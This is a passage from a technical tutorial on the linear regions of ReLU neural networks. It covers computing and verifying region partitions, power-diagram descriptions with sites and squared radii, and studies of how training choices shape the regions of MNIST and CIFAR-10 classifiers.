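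| same type of network, second slice | 82,817 | 7.5 minutes | 185 |
| same type of network, third slice | 119,895 | 14.0 minutes | 143 |
| VGG16, 138 million parameters | about 1,000 | about 7 minutes | 2.4 |

The time per region is about 400 times longer for VGG16, a large image classifier, than for the single layer. Each polygon needs its own affine map through the preceding layers, which takes a lot of computation in a large network even if the polygon is tiny. For the smaller VGG11, the time rose roughly in proportion to the area of the window. The polygons do not depend on each other, so users can divide a large window among several processors.

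### Rounding errors and memory

Networks are usually trained in single precision, which has about seven significant digits. Most SplineCam operations need double precision, which has about 16, because SplineCam finds the corners by solving systems of linear equations.

The crossing point of two nearly parallel lines is very sensitive to error. If one line shifts by a small distance, the crossing moves by about that distance divided by the angle between the lines in radians. Among 1,000 lines with random directions, the two closest to parallel typically differ by about 3 × 10^−6 radians. In single precision, a rounding error of 6 × 10^−8 can therefore move their crossing by 0.02. An average region in the 1,000-unit example is only about 0.005 wide, so the error could put a corner several polygons away from its true position. In double precision, the same calculation gives a shift of less than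 10^−10.

Double precision takes twice the memory of single precision, which matters for convolutional layers. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so writing it as an ordinary weight matrix gives a huge matrix of mostly zeros. For the first layer of VGG16 and a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, the matrix has 262,144 rows and 12,288 columns. Storing it in full would take about 26 gigabytes in double precision, although no row has more than 27 nonzero entries. SplineCam therefore stores only the nonzero entries and looks up rows as needed.

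### Which networks have an exact partition

All these procedures extend beyond plain ReLU networks. Hanin and Rolnick prove that activation regions are convex for every piecewise linear activation function, if the activation pattern records which linear piece each unit is on. For a leaky ReLU, a unit's boundary is still where its sum is zero, and the matrix D has the small slope instead of 0 on its diagonal. Jane Street's drawings show leaky ReLU networks with a slope of 0.02, because small ReLU networks easily get stuck during training.

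Convolutions are affine, so they add no boundaries of their own. Batch normalization, which rescales the sums in a layer, adds none either once training has ended, because its scales are then fixed numbers that we can merge into the weights. A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to the input of a later one. Within a region, both are affine functions of the network's input, so their sum is affine too, and a program only has to keep the affine maps of the earlier layers. Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, have no exact linear regions to draw.

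Max pooling passes on the largest value in a small block of units. It is piecewise linear, with boundaries where the two largest values in a block are equal. For a block of four, the activation pattern must record which value is largest, which adds three inequalities to the description of a region.

In theory, SplineCam covers max pooling, but Humayun and colleagues replaced it "for simplicity" in their experiments with VGG11 and VGG16. They used average pooling after the first convolution and convolutions with larger strides in the deeper layers, so their pictures and timings are for modified versions of these networks. Anyone who makes the same replacement in a network already trained with max pooling will draw the partition of a different function, and should at least check that the accuracy has not changed much.

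### The region around a single image

For a single image, we can write down the exact region in all 784 dimensions without drawing a plane. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, run the image x* through the network and take the gradient of each unit's sum h with respect to the input. As long as the earlier layers keep their states, the sum equals w·x + b, where

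w = the gradient of h at x*

b = h(x*) − w·x*

If the unit is off at x*, we multiply w and b by −1. Either way, the unit keeps its state where w·x + b ≥ 0. These inequalities, one per unit, define the region.

At the point (3.5, 1) in the example network, the three sums are 1.5, −1 and 0.5, so the units are on, off and on. The inequalities are x1 − 2 ≥ 0, 2 − x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − 3 ≥ 0. The first is redundant because any x1 that is at least 3 is also above 2.

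Zhang and Wu's MNIST networks have three hidden layers of 1,024 units, which gives 3,072 inequalities. The lower and upper limits on each of the 784 pixels add another 1,568, for a total of 4,640. Many may be redundant, but checking takes a lot of computation, because each inequality requires solving a linear program that minimises w·x + b subject to all the others. If the minimum is not below zero, the inequality is redundant. With thousands of inequalities per region, Zhang and Wu left the redundant ones in when they measured the angles between boundaries. Listing the region's corners instead would be infeasible, since the pixel limits alone form a cube with 2^784 corners.

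The same inequalities give the polygon around the image on any slice through it. We replace x with x0 + Tu and cut the window along each of the 3,072 lines, keeping the side that contains the image. This takes one cut per unit, so it requires much less computation than the whole partition.

It is also possible to find the largest ball that fits inside the region. A ball with centre z and radius r fits if z is at least r away from every boundary. Writing |w| for the length of w, we therefore look for the largest r that satisfies

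w·z + b ≥ r|w| for every unit

and keeps every pixel of z at least r away from its limits. These conditions are linear in z and r, so this is a single linear program with 785 unknowns.

The radius measures how narrow the region is, but not how large. In the example, the region around (3.5, 1) within the square from 0 to 4 is a rectangle of width 1 and height 2. The largest circle in it has a radius of 1/2, and would have the same radius if the rectangle were a hundred times as high. Its centre can be anywhere from (3.5, 0.5) to (3.5, 1.5), so the largest ball in a region is not always unique. For MNIST, the centre may also look quite unlike the image, because the background of a digit is black, the lowest pixel value, while every pixel of the centre must be at least the radius r above that value.

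The ball is also useful in the other procedures. A region has no area or volume exactly when its largest ball has radius zero, so requiring a positive radius removes such regions, which can still pass a feasibility test. The ball's centre is a safe point inside the region for reading the activation pattern.

### Listing every region without a slice

Some programs compute the whole partition of a network with more than two inputs. Robinson and colleagues add boundaries one at a time and use a linear program to check whether each boundary crosses a region. To reduce the number of checks, they store each split region and its two parts in a binary tree. If a new boundary misses a region, it also misses all the parts of that region, so the program can skip them. The largest network they report had 31,835 regions and took around a minute on a six-core desktop computer. They stopped at four inputs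 because the number of regions grew too quickly. The running time depended much more on the number of linear programs than on their size.

In 2025, two papers presented algorithms that go through the activation patterns layer by layer. The algorithm in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* chooses a state for every unit of the first layer, then for every unit of the second, and so on. If the inequalities become contradictory at some layer, it drops all patterns that begin with the same choices. The paper compared 50 untrained networks with skip connections and 50 without, all with six layers of five units. The algorithm found an average of 207 regions in the networks with skip connections and 118 in those without.

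In *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2025) translate a network into a list of regions, each paired with its affine function. Their algorithm calls itself once for every possible combination of states in the next layer, which allows a short proof by induction that the list is correct. It drops a combination as soon as a linear program shows that no input produces it. Before going through the combinations, it can compute the largest and smallest values of a unit's sum over all allowed inputs. If both have the same sign, the unit never switches, and each such unit halves the number of combinations.

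Preto and Finger tested the algorithm on random networks with up to 50 hidden units. They found at most 1,852 regions with five layers of ten units, and at most 228 with ten layers of five units. The first network had ten inputs and the second only five, so the shape of the hidden layers alone does not explain the difference. Preto and Finger expect the lists of regions to become unmanageable for networks of practical size. *Hyperlyve* (2026) runs the enumeration in parallel to make it faster, and uses it to certify the stability of systems that involve deep ReLU networks.

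SplineCam is the most convenient starting point for drawing. This Python library handles networks built in PyTorch as a plain sequence of layers, and it comes with a notebook that runs in a browser on Google Colab. The code for both 2025 algorithms is also public. The Jane Street post gives its procedure in a few lines of pseudocode, enough to write a program for small networks. Jane Street's *Seeing neural nets, piece by piece* describes a later animation, made with Python and the plotting library Matplotlib, that shows the output as brightness and the gradient as hue. Colouring by gradient shows linear regions, because neighbouring activation regions with the same affine map get the same hue, while colouring by activation pattern shows activation regions.

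### Checking a computed partition

A program that computes regions usually works with its own copy of the network, in which every layer is a matrix. SplineCam has a function that runs random inputs through the original network and the copy and compares the outputs. This catches mistakes in converting the layers, such as a convolution with the wrong padding, but it does not check whether the computed polygons are correct.

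*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives an algorithm that finds every point on a line segment where a network's affine map changes, often within seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. We can check the polygons independently by running this algorithm on a few lines across the window and comparing the points it finds with the places where the lines cross the polygons' sides. In the example network, the activation pattern should change along the line x2 = 2.5 only at x1 = 2 and x1 = 2.5.

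*Expressivity Saturation* (2026) tests its counting program against the upper limit on the number of pieces into which a network can divide a line, which is (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)…(nL + 1) for layers of n1, n2, …, nL units. This test can detect only a very large overcount. For three layers of 64 units the limit is 274,625, while Hanin and Rolnick found that the number of regions along a line is usually close to the number of units, here 192.

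The number of polygons in a partition made by SplineCam or by splitting should also agree with Euler's formula, which says that corners minus edges plus polygons equals 1. The count includes all corners, even those where several polygons meet, and all edges between neighbouring corners. The example has 13 corners, 19 edges and 7 polygons, so the result is 13 − 19 + 7 = 1. A different result means that the program has lost a polygon or counted one twice.

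A stronger check can prove the partition correct, apart from rounding. For each polygon, we run the corners through the original network and confirm that no unit's sum is positive at one corner and negative at another. If this holds for the first layer, no first-layer unit switches inside the polygon. The second layer's sums are then affine there, so their signs at the corners show whether any second-layer unit switches inside. The same argument applies to each later layer, so each polygon lies inside a single region. If all polygons also have different activation patterns, no two share a region. Finally, we check that the polygons' areas add up to the area of the window. This rules out a polygon that covers only part of its region, because no other polygon could fill the gap.

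In the example, the areas are 4, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0.5 and 3.5, which add up to the square's area of 16. A large partition has about as many corners as polygons, so the check takes about one run of the network per polygon. Most corners lie on unit boundaries, where some sums should be exactly zero but come out slightly positive or negative, so the check needs a tolerance. It cannot confirm or rule out regions so thin that the sums in them stay within this tolerance. Recomputing those parts of the plane with more digits can settle whether such regions exist.

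## Describing a cell by its site, its squared radius and its map

Describing a region by its borders takes one inequality per unit. A power diagram instead uses one point, the site, and one number, the squared radius. For an MNIST network the site has 784 coordinates, one per pixel, so we can display it as an image without choosing a slice. Papers on networks call the site a "centroid", but it is neither a typical member of the region nor its centre of mass.

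### Power diagrams

Take two sites in the plane, (0, 0) and (5, 0), and assign every point to the nearer one. The border between the two cells is the vertical line x1 = 2.5, halfway between the sites. This is a Voronoi diagram. For a power diagram, we draw a circle around each site and subtract its squared radius from the squared distance. If μ is the site and s the squared radius, a point x goes to the site with the smallest value of

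|x − μ|² − s

Suppose the circle around (0, 0) has radius 2 and the circle around (5, 0) has radius 1. The two values are equal where x1² − 4 = (x1 − 5)² − 1, which gives x1 = 2.8, so the border is closer to the smaller circle's site. If the larger circle's radius increases to 6, the border moves to x1 = 6, and the site (5, 0) no longer lies in its own cell. With three or more sites, a site can have no cell at all.

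The term |x|² appears in the expression for every site, so it cancels when we compare two sites, leaving a difference that is affine in x. The border between two cells is therefore straight and perpendicular to the line through their sites. Adding the same number to every squared radius changes no comparison, so squared radii can be negative, although no real circle has a negative squared radius.

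A slice through a power diagram is also a power diagram. Each site moves to the nearest point on the slicing plane, and its squared radius decreases by the square of the distance it moved.

### From affine functions to sites

Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, prove that every ReLU layer divides its input space into the cells of a power diagram. The key is an identity that holds for any vector a and number b:

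|x − a|² − (2b + |a|²) = |x|² − 2(a·x + b)

Suppose we have several affine functions a·x + b and want to know which is largest at x. Since |x|² is the same for all of them, the largest function is the one for which the left side is smallest. So each function gets the site a and the squared radius 2b + |a|². (An earlier version of the paper changes the sign of the squared radius between two theorems. The conference version by Balestriero and colleagues uses the sign given here throughout.)

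A ReLU unit outputs the larger of two affine functions, 0 and w·x + b. Its two cells have sites 0 and w and squared radii 0 and 2b + |w|², respectively.

For a whole layer, we add up the outputs of all units. Pick any subset of the units and add their functions w·x + b. The subset with the largest total contains exactly the units whose sums are positive, which are the units that are on. The sum of the layer's outputs is therefore the largest of 2^m affine functions, one for each activation pattern of the m units. By the identity, the cell of a pattern has

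site = the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on

squared radius = 2 × (the sum of their biases) + |site|²

Patterns that cannot occur have empty cells. The same argument works for leaky ReLUs and max pooling, which also take the largest of several affine functions.

The same m weight vectors determine all 2^m sites, so the sites are not independent. Changing one unit's weights moves the half of the sites whose patterns have that unit on. This structure also makes it easy to find the cell that contains an input. In a 1,024-unit layer, it can be found by checking the signs of 1,024 sums, without calculating the distance to each of the 2^1024 sites.

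### The first layer of the example network

The first layer of the seven-region network has the units max(0, x1 − 2) and max(0, x2 − 2). Their weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both biases are −2.

| Units 1 and 2 | Sum of outputs | Site | Squared radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| on, off | x1 − 2 | (1, 0) | −4 + 1 = −3 |
| off, on | x2 − 2 | (0, 1) | −4 + 1 = −3 |
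| on, on | x1 + x2 − 4 | (1, 1) | −8 + 2 = −6 |

At the point (3, 1), the squared distances minus the squared radii are 10, 8, 12 and 10, in the order of the table. The second value is the smallest, which matches the first unit being on and the second unit being off there.

The site (1, 0) lies outside its own cell, which is the quarter where x1 > 2 and x2 < 2. At (1, 0), the value for this site is 0 + 3 = 3, while the value for (0, 0) is 1. All four sites lie in the lower left quarter, where both units are off.

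Multiplying the first unit's weight and bias by 3 gives max(0, 3x1 − 6). The unit still switches at x1 = 2, so all four cells stay the same. But the site (1, 0) moves to (3, 0), which lies inside its cell, and (1, 1) moves to (3, 1), which is still outside its cell. If we also divide the next layer's weight on this unit by 3, the network still computes the same function. Whether a first-layer site lies in its own cell can therefore depend on a choice of scale that has no effect on the output.

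The borders also stay where they are if we add the same vector v to every site and add 2v·μ + |v|² to its squared radius, where μ is the old site. A site therefore need not resemble the inputs in its cell. For example, we could choose v so that the site of a cell full of handwritten fours is a photograph of a cat. Network papers sometimes compare sites to the centres in k-means clustering, but each of those centres is the average of the points assigned to it, so it does resemble them.

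### How later layers subdivide the cells

The power diagram of a second layer lies in the space of first-layer outputs. To bring it back to the input space, take one first-layer cell, where the first layer computes Ax + c. A second-layer unit with weights w and bias b then computes

w·(Ax + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x + (w·c + b)

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. Inside this cell, the unit acts like a first-layer unit with weight vector Aᵀw and bias w·c + b. The second layer therefore divides the cell by a power diagram of its own. If μ2 is the sum of the second-layer weight vectors of the units that are on, and β2 the sum of their biases, then

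site = Aᵀμ2

squared radius = 2(μ2·c + β2) + |Aᵀμ2|²

In the lower right quarter of the example, the third unit's sum is x1 − 3. Its two sites there are (0, 0) with squared radius 0 for off, and (1, 0) with squared radius −6 + 1 = −5 for on. The values are equal where x1 = 3, so the border is the same vertical line as before. In the lower left quarter the sum is always −1. Both sites are (0, 0), with squared radius 0 for off and −2 for on. Off has the larger squared radius, so the unit is off throughout this quarter and does not divide it.

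Each of these power diagrams covers the whole plane, but only the part inside its own quarter is used. Balestriero and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three units in the first layer and eight in the second. They draw a separate power diagram for each of four first-layer regions, cut each diagram down to its region, and put the four pieces together. A third layer subdivides every cell made by the first two layers in the same way, and so on. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) defines the partition of a ReLU network by the same induction, with each layer subdividing the partition made by the layers before it.

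The sites from all these small diagrams cannot, in general, be used together as the sites of one large diagram, as Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*. The version of the example with the third unit reversed, max(0, −h), is a counterexample. At (1, 1) both first-layer units are off, and the site for this region is (0, 0) with squared radius 2. The region where all three units are on has the site (−1, −1) with squared radius 12. The point (1, 1) gets the value 2 − 2 = 0 for the first site and 8 − 12 = −4 for the second, so the large diagram would put it in the wrong region.

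### The whole partition as one power diagram

With different sites, however, the whole partition is also a single power diagram, except for a negligible set of weights. To find these sites, we need a convex function that is affine on each region and bends at every border. A function is convex if its slope never decreases along any straight line. A convex function made of finitely many affine pieces equals the largest of those pieces at every point, so the identity above turns it into a power diagram.

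The sum of all unit outputs bends at every border, but it may not be convex. When we cross a first-layer unit's boundary from off to on, its output starts to rise, which bends the sum upwards. Units in later layers receive this output, possibly with a negative weight, so their outputs can bend downwards at the same place. The downward bend is at most a fixed multiple of the upward one, and that multiple depends on the later weights. If we multiply all first-layer outputs by a large enough number before adding, the upward bend is larger than the downward one at every first-layer boundary.

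The same reasoning applies to the second layer. First-layer outputs don't bend at second-layer boundaries, so we only need to weight the second layer enough to outweigh the third and later ones. We therefore choose the weighting from the last layer back to the first. The resulting function bends upwards at every boundary and nowhere else, so its affine pieces are exactly the activation regions.

For the reversed example, doubling the first-layer outputs is enough. Where x2 < 2, crossing x1 = 2 from left to right lowers the slope of the third unit's output by 1 and raises that of the first unit's output by 1. Doubling the first unit's output makes that increase 2, which leaves an upward bend of 1. The table compares the sites of this single diagram with those from the subdivision.

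| Units 1, 2 and 3 | Subdivision: site, squared radius | Single diagram: affine piece | Single diagram: site, squared radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off, on | (0, 0), 2 | 1 | (0, 0), 2 |
| on, off, on | (−1, 0), 7 | x1 − 1 | (1, 0), −1 |
| off, on, on | (0, −1), 7 | x2 − 1 | (0, 1), −1 |
| on, on, on | (−1, −1), 12 | x1 + x2 − 3 | (1, 1), −4 |
| on, off, off | (0, 0), 0 | 2x1 − 4 | (2, 0), −4 |
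| off, on, off | (0, 0), 0 | 2x2 − 4 | (0, 2), −4 |
| on, on, off | (0, 0), 0 | 2x1 + 2x2 − 8 | (2, 2), −8 |

At (1, 1), the seven values in the last column's diagram are 0, 2, 2, 4, 6, 6 and 10, so the diagram now assigns the point to the correct region. The second row's site is at (−1, 0) in one description and at (1, 0) in the other. Tripling the first-layer outputs instead of doubling them would move that site to (2, 0).

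Geometers call a partition that comes from a convex function in this way a regular, or coherent, subdivision. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes this partition as the coarsest one for which every hidden unit and the output are affine on each cell.

Not every partition into convex pieces is a power diagram. For example, extending the sides of a triangle PQR, with PQ extended beyond Q, QR beyond R and RP beyond P, divides the plane into the triangle and three outer pieces. The line from P through Q has one outer piece on one side, and the triangle and a second outer piece on the other. In a power diagram, the sites of these three pieces would have to lie on one line perpendicular to PQ. But the triangle and the second outer piece also share the border QR, so their two sites would have to lie on a line perpendicular to QR. Both conditions can hold only if the two sites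 coincide, and then the two pieces cannot share a border.

The result excludes some partitions, but it excludes them for both random and trained weights. Finding that a trained network's partition is a power diagram is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything.

### Showing the site as an image

To compute the site for a given image we don't need any other region. The site for a layer is the gradient, with respect to the input, of the sum of that layer's outputs. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, gives it in a single backward pass. The squared radius then follows from

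squared radius = |site|² + 2 × (the sum of the outputs − site·x)

At the point (3.5, 1), the original example network outputs 0.5 and has gradient (1, 0). The formula gives 1 + 2 × (0.5 − 3.5) = −5, as before. The site here is the one from the subdivision, which papers normally use.

A simple saliency map shows the gradient of one output with respect to each pixel, which is how strongly a small change in that pixel would change the output. The site is therefore the sum of the saliency maps of all units in the layer, as Balestriero and colleagues note. Bright pixels in a site image are those that would raise the total output if they became brighter, and the image does not show an ideal input at the centre of the region.

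The same paper shows sites for a photograph of a horse from CIFAR-10, layer by layer, in a convolutional network and a ResNet (a network with skip connections), before and after training. The sites look less like a horse in deeper layers, and training speeds up this drift. Balestriero and colleagues attribute this to the radii, which they say begin to dominate and push the sites out of their cells. But the squared radius comes from the same weights as the site, so their account is more a description of the drift than an explanation.

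The likeness in the early layers also needs no training. Suppose the first-layer weights are random, with no preferred direction, and the biases are zero. A unit is on when w·x is positive, so the weight vectors of the units that are on all lean slightly towards x. When we add them up, the leanings accumulate while the rest largely averages out. With m units and n inputs, the cosine similarity between the site and the input is about

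r / √(1 + r²), with r = √(m / (πn))

A cosine similarity of 1 means two pictures are the same apart from brightness, and 0 means they are unrelated. For 1,024 random units and the 784 pixels of MNIST, the formula gives 0.54, so even an untrained layer has sites that are noisy copies of its inputs. The effect is easier to get with convolutional units because each has far fewer inputs.

### Site images of trained classifiers

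At the output of a classifier, the site is the gradient of the sum of all class scores. This is an odd quantity to look at, because the prediction depends only on the differences between scores. In a classifier with ten classes, a skip connection that adds the same linear function v·x to every score would change no predictions but would move every site by 10v. We could therefore choose v to make the site image for one chosen input match any picture.

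Training does little to fix this. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also depends only on the differences between scores. Its gradients with respect to the scores always add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors, which keeps the random value it had before training. The site of the whole classifier is then a random combination, chosen at initialization, of the gradients of the last hidden layer. Since training does change the hidden layers, a site image can still show which pixels they react to, but it cannot show which class those pixels favour. (Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, shrinks the sum as well, and optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately can change it.)

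Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, make the strongest case for reading sites as features. In their site images for large pre-trained image classifiers, edges and other details of the photograph stand out. Averaging the sites of many slightly altered copies of the photograph makes these details clearer, and they are clearer still in a network trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. For networks with random weights, the averaged images show nothing recognisable. This check matters because some saliency methods give nearly the same picture for trained and untrained networks.

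They hypothesize that the features a network uses correspond to directions in the space of sites. One test uses a network with two inputs that learned to tell the inside of a star from the outside. The sites for points along the edges of the star fall on straight lines. With a single output, the site is the gradient, and near a straight edge the output changes mainly at right angles to that edge. Points along one edge should therefore have gradients that point in roughly the same direction but differ in length, so we would expect these lines from any network that learned the star well.

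Another test used Fashion-MNIST images in ten colours, where the colour matched the type of clothing to varying degrees, from always to not at all. A linear classifier could read the colour from the network's internal activations even when it was useless for the task, but could read it from the sites only to the extent that it was relevant. This supports the view that sites omit information the network does not use. However, the result partly follows from how the site is defined. The site depends on the input only through the activation pattern, so a colour that hardly switches any units can have little effect on it.

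Walker and colleagues leave the squared radii out of their study. Without them, the sites don't determine where any region lies.

### When a site looks like its input

In some trained networks, the site of an image closely resembles the image. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) trained two convolutional networks without biases on 1,024 images from CIFAR-10. Training for the first used ordinary weight decay. Training for the second added a penalty on the sum of the squared entries of the region maps at the training images. The second network's sites resemble the images much more closely. Walker and colleagues take this as a sign that its region maps better represent the features of the data.

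The likeness also has a simpler explanation. In a network without biases, the offset c is zero, so the output for an image x is Ax. The penalty removes any part of a row of A that is perpendicular to x, because that part adds to the size of A without changing the output. Each row is then a multiple of x. The site is the sum of the rows, so it is also a multiple of x, unless the rows cancel.

In their 2026 paper on sparse data, Walker and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for biases. It assumes that the loss on each training image can change independently of the others, and limits the combined size of the region map and offset at each image. The rows of the lowest-loss classifier's region map at each training image are then all multiples of that image, so the classifier compares nearby inputs with the training image as a template. They write that no underlying structure connects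 the data as this classifier treats it.

Their experiments agree with this. When they trained a fully connected network on part of MNIST, more data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) reduced the alignment between region maps and images. A site that closely copies its input may therefore mean that the network treats the image as an isolated example, rather than that it has learned features many images share.

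### Showing the region map as images

The region map contains more information than the site. For an MNIST classifier, A has one row of 784 numbers for each of the ten digits, and each row forms a 28 by 28 picture. If a pixel is bright in the picture for "4", brightening that pixel in the input raises the score for 4, as long as the input stays in the same region.

Montúfar and colleagues used such pictures of hidden units to test their folding theory. They took pairs of images that gave a unit similar outputs and altered one image in each pair until the outputs were equal. The unit then mapped two different inputs to the same value, as the theory predicts.

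In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) show all ten rows as pictures for one handwritten 4 in four MNIST networks. In a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, the pictures look like an ideal shape for each digit. In a small convolutional network and the much larger Inception-v3, the strokes of this particular 4 are more prominent. In ResNet-152 the pictures are hard to interpret. A network can perform well without readable rows, since ResNet-152 classifies 98.9% of the test images correctly, against 96.0% for the single-hidden-layer network.

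These pictures describe one region. To test how far they apply to others, Sattelberg and colleagues grouped the rows from all training images into clusters, separately for each digit. For each test image, they then replaced the network's own rows with the nearest cluster centres and classified the image again.

| Network | Correct with its own rows | One cluster per digit | Ten clusters per digit |
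|---|---|---|---|
| 128 hidden units | 96.0% | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| small convolutional network | 98.1% | 67.7% | 86.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 99.1% | 9.7% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 14.3% | 81.7% |

With one cluster, the same ten pictures are used for every image. For the network with 128 hidden units, they still classify 86.8% of the test images correctly, so its ideal digit shapes summarise much of what it does everywhere. For Inception-v3, they are no better than guessing, and a row from one region is little guide to the network as a whole. The jump to 96.6% with ten clusters is less impressive than it looks, because choosing the nearest centre requires running the network on the test image and computing its rows, so the choice itself can already contain much of the answer.

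Even within one region, the ten pictures show only the rows and leave out the offsets. The score for a digit is its row times the image plus its entry in c. Pixels that are black in the input add nothing to the score, however bright they are in the row's picture. Some pixels near the edge are black in every MNIST training image. In a fully connected network, the first-layer weights on these pixels get zero gradient from the loss, so without weight decay they keep their random starting values and appear as noise in every row.

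The difference between two rows is often more useful than either row alone. Write a4 and a9 for the rows of the digits 4 and 9, and c4 and c9 for their offsets. Inside the region, the network scores 4 above 9 exactly where

(a4 − a9)·x + (c4 − c9) > 0

The picture of a4 − a9 shows which pixels favour a 4 over a 9 and gives the direction in which the choice between them changes fastest. Anything added equally to all ten scores cancels in this difference, so it avoids the ambiguity that affects the site. The picture is exact only up to the nearest unit boundary, which a very small change to the image usually reaches. Crossing that boundary switches one unit and changes the map only by that unit's contribution, so the picture often changes gradually from one region to the next.

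## Reading the regions of a trained classifier

A picture of a trained MNIST classifier usually has two kinds of line. Thin lines mark the unit boundaries, which together outline the regions on the slice. A thicker or coloured line marks the decision boundary.

### Bends, crowding and absent units

Inside one region, the boundary between the digits 4 and 9 is the straight line on the slice where (a4 − a9)·x + (c4 − c9) = 0. Where this line crosses a unit boundary, one unit switches and a4 − a9 changes by kw. Here w is the gradient of the unit's sum, and k is how much more the unit's output adds to the score for 4 than to the score for 9. The line bends sharply if kw is large compared with a4 − a9, and not at all if k is zero. Its only other corners are where a third digit's score becomes the highest.

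Suppose h in the seven-region example is the difference between two class scores. The decision boundary is then the example's bent line, which turns by 45 degrees at (3, 2) because the second unit switches on there and adds (0, 1) to the gradient (1, 0). If that unit's weight in h were 0.1 instead of 1, the turn would be less than 6 degrees. A decision boundary can therefore look straight even in an area crowded with unit boundaries, because they show where the scores can bend but not how much they bend.

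A drawing that leaves out some layers' boundaries can also make regions look larger than they are. Novak and colleagues drew a network with 15 layers of 300 units on a plane through three MNIST images. After training, the images lay in areas with few lines, but the drawing shows only the last hidden layer's boundaries, so these areas may contain many boundaries from the other 14 layers. Each unit's output is also capped at 6, which gives the unit a second boundary.

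Some units never switch inside the window. A first-layer unit in a fully connected network has a weight on every pixel, so its boundary crosses almost any plane, though perhaps outside the window. A first-layer convolutional unit has weights on only a small patch of the image. If that patch is black in all three images that define the plane, it is black everywhere on the plane, and the unit's sum never changes. This alone can keep the boundaries of many convolutional units out of an MNIST slice.

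### Batch normalization and dropout

Zhang and Wu trained fully connected MNIST classifiers in three ways and compared the resulting networks, which had similar accuracy. One network was plain, one used batch normalization, and one used dropout, which randomly switches off units at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any single unit.

Zhang and Wu's pictures come from networks with three layers of 20 units, which keeps the lines readable. One row of pictures colours each region by the share of units that are on, and another colours the slice by predicted digit. Both batch normalization and dropout produced many more regions than plain training. The regions were fairly even in size with batch normalization, while dropout produced many boundaries that ran in similar directions and crowded around the decision boundary. The same differences appeared in small networks trained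 to separate two spirals in the plane, where the drawing needs no slice. All three of these networks classified every test point correctly.

The measurements come from much larger networks, with three layers of 1,024 units. Sixty straight lines can cut a plane into at most 1,831 polygons, and 3,072 lines into at most about 4.7 million, so a drawing of the larger networks would be hard to read. The larger networks' test accuracy ranged from 97.5% to 98.3% across two learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

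Zhang and Wu measured the largest ball that fits inside a region, in all 784 dimensions, for regions at three kinds of point:

- a test image
- the last point with the original label on the straight line from a test image to the average image of another digit
- the last such point on the line to an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to make the network misclassify it

Batch normalization led to the smallest balls. Dropout narrowed the regions on the way to another digit. These regions were usually narrower than the ones around test images, which Zhang and Wu attribute to the extra detail that a curved decision boundary requires. The regions on the way to adversarial examples resembled those around test images, as one might expect, since an adversarial example lies close to its original. The higher learning rate made the sizes vary more, though less so with batch normalization.

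They also compared the directions of all 3,072 boundaries that define a single region. Boundaries from deeper layers were closer to parallel. Dropout and a higher learning rate strengthened this tendency, while batch normalization made the directions closer to perpendicular. Randomly chosen directions in 784 dimensions are typically within about 2 degrees of perpendicular, so dropout moves the boundaries further from a random arrangement than batch normalization does. One plausible reason is that dropout encourages several units to compute similar functions, and such units would have similar boundaries.

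### Several classes in one region

A region has one affine map but can contain points with different predicted classes. For 1,000 test images, Zhang and Wu searched the region around each image for points that the network assigns to other digits. Because all ten scores are affine within the region, they could use convex optimisation to find the point where each digit's probability is highest. They counted a digit if the network predicted it at that point.

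| Network | Classes per region, learning rate 0.001 | Classes per region, learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| plain | 1.116 | 8.766 |
| batch normalization | 1.083 | 2.622 |
| dropout | 1.012 | 1.048 |

In the plain network with the lower learning rate, the region around a test image contains points that the network assigns to almost nine of the ten classes on average. The true numbers may be higher, because the method can miss a class. For example, at the point where a 4 is most probable, a 9 may be even more probable, and the method then misses the 4 even if the network predicts a 4 elsewhere in the region. A linear program that maximises the lead of one score over all the others would avoid this.

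Zhang and Wu say the result contradicts a conjecture by Hanin and Rolnick that two points in the same region are unlikely to get different labels. The original remark concerns only inputs that are closer together than the typical distance to a region boundary. Such inputs probably share a region, and Hanin and Rolnick infer that they are "unlikely to be classified differently". Their measurements suggest that the typical distance is below 0.001 for 3,072 units. The points in Zhang and Wu's search were much farther away. In the plain networks, the farthest of the ten was on average 24 to 26 from the test image, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. Two random MNIST images are about 20 apart on that scale. The table therefore refutes the inference that points in the same region get the same label, at least for the lower learning rate, but not the conclusion about very close inputs. At the higher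 learning rate, even the general claim mostly holds, since an average of 1.116 classes per region means that at most 12% of the regions contain more than one class.

Region size cannot explain the jump from 1.116 to 8.766, because the farthest points were slightly closer to the image at the lower learning rate (23.81 against 26.35). The region maps must therefore differ, with the predicted digit's lead shrinking faster relative to its size across the region. This difference does not show in the two networks' accuracies, which were 97.8% and 98.0%.

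*Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) reports a related pattern, but uses "region" to mean a connected area with a single predicted label. Higher learning rates and smaller batches typically led to fewer such areas. Both results suggest that larger training steps simplify the map of predicted classes, although the first counts classes within a linear region and the second counts areas that can each span many linear regions.

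Batch normalization did not have the same effect in convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10 with the higher learning rate, Zhang and Wu found 7.811 classes per region with plain training, 9.984 with batch normalization and 2.901 with dropout. Batch normalization still brought the farthest points closer, from 27.08 to 20.85, so the regions seem to have become smaller while containing more classes.

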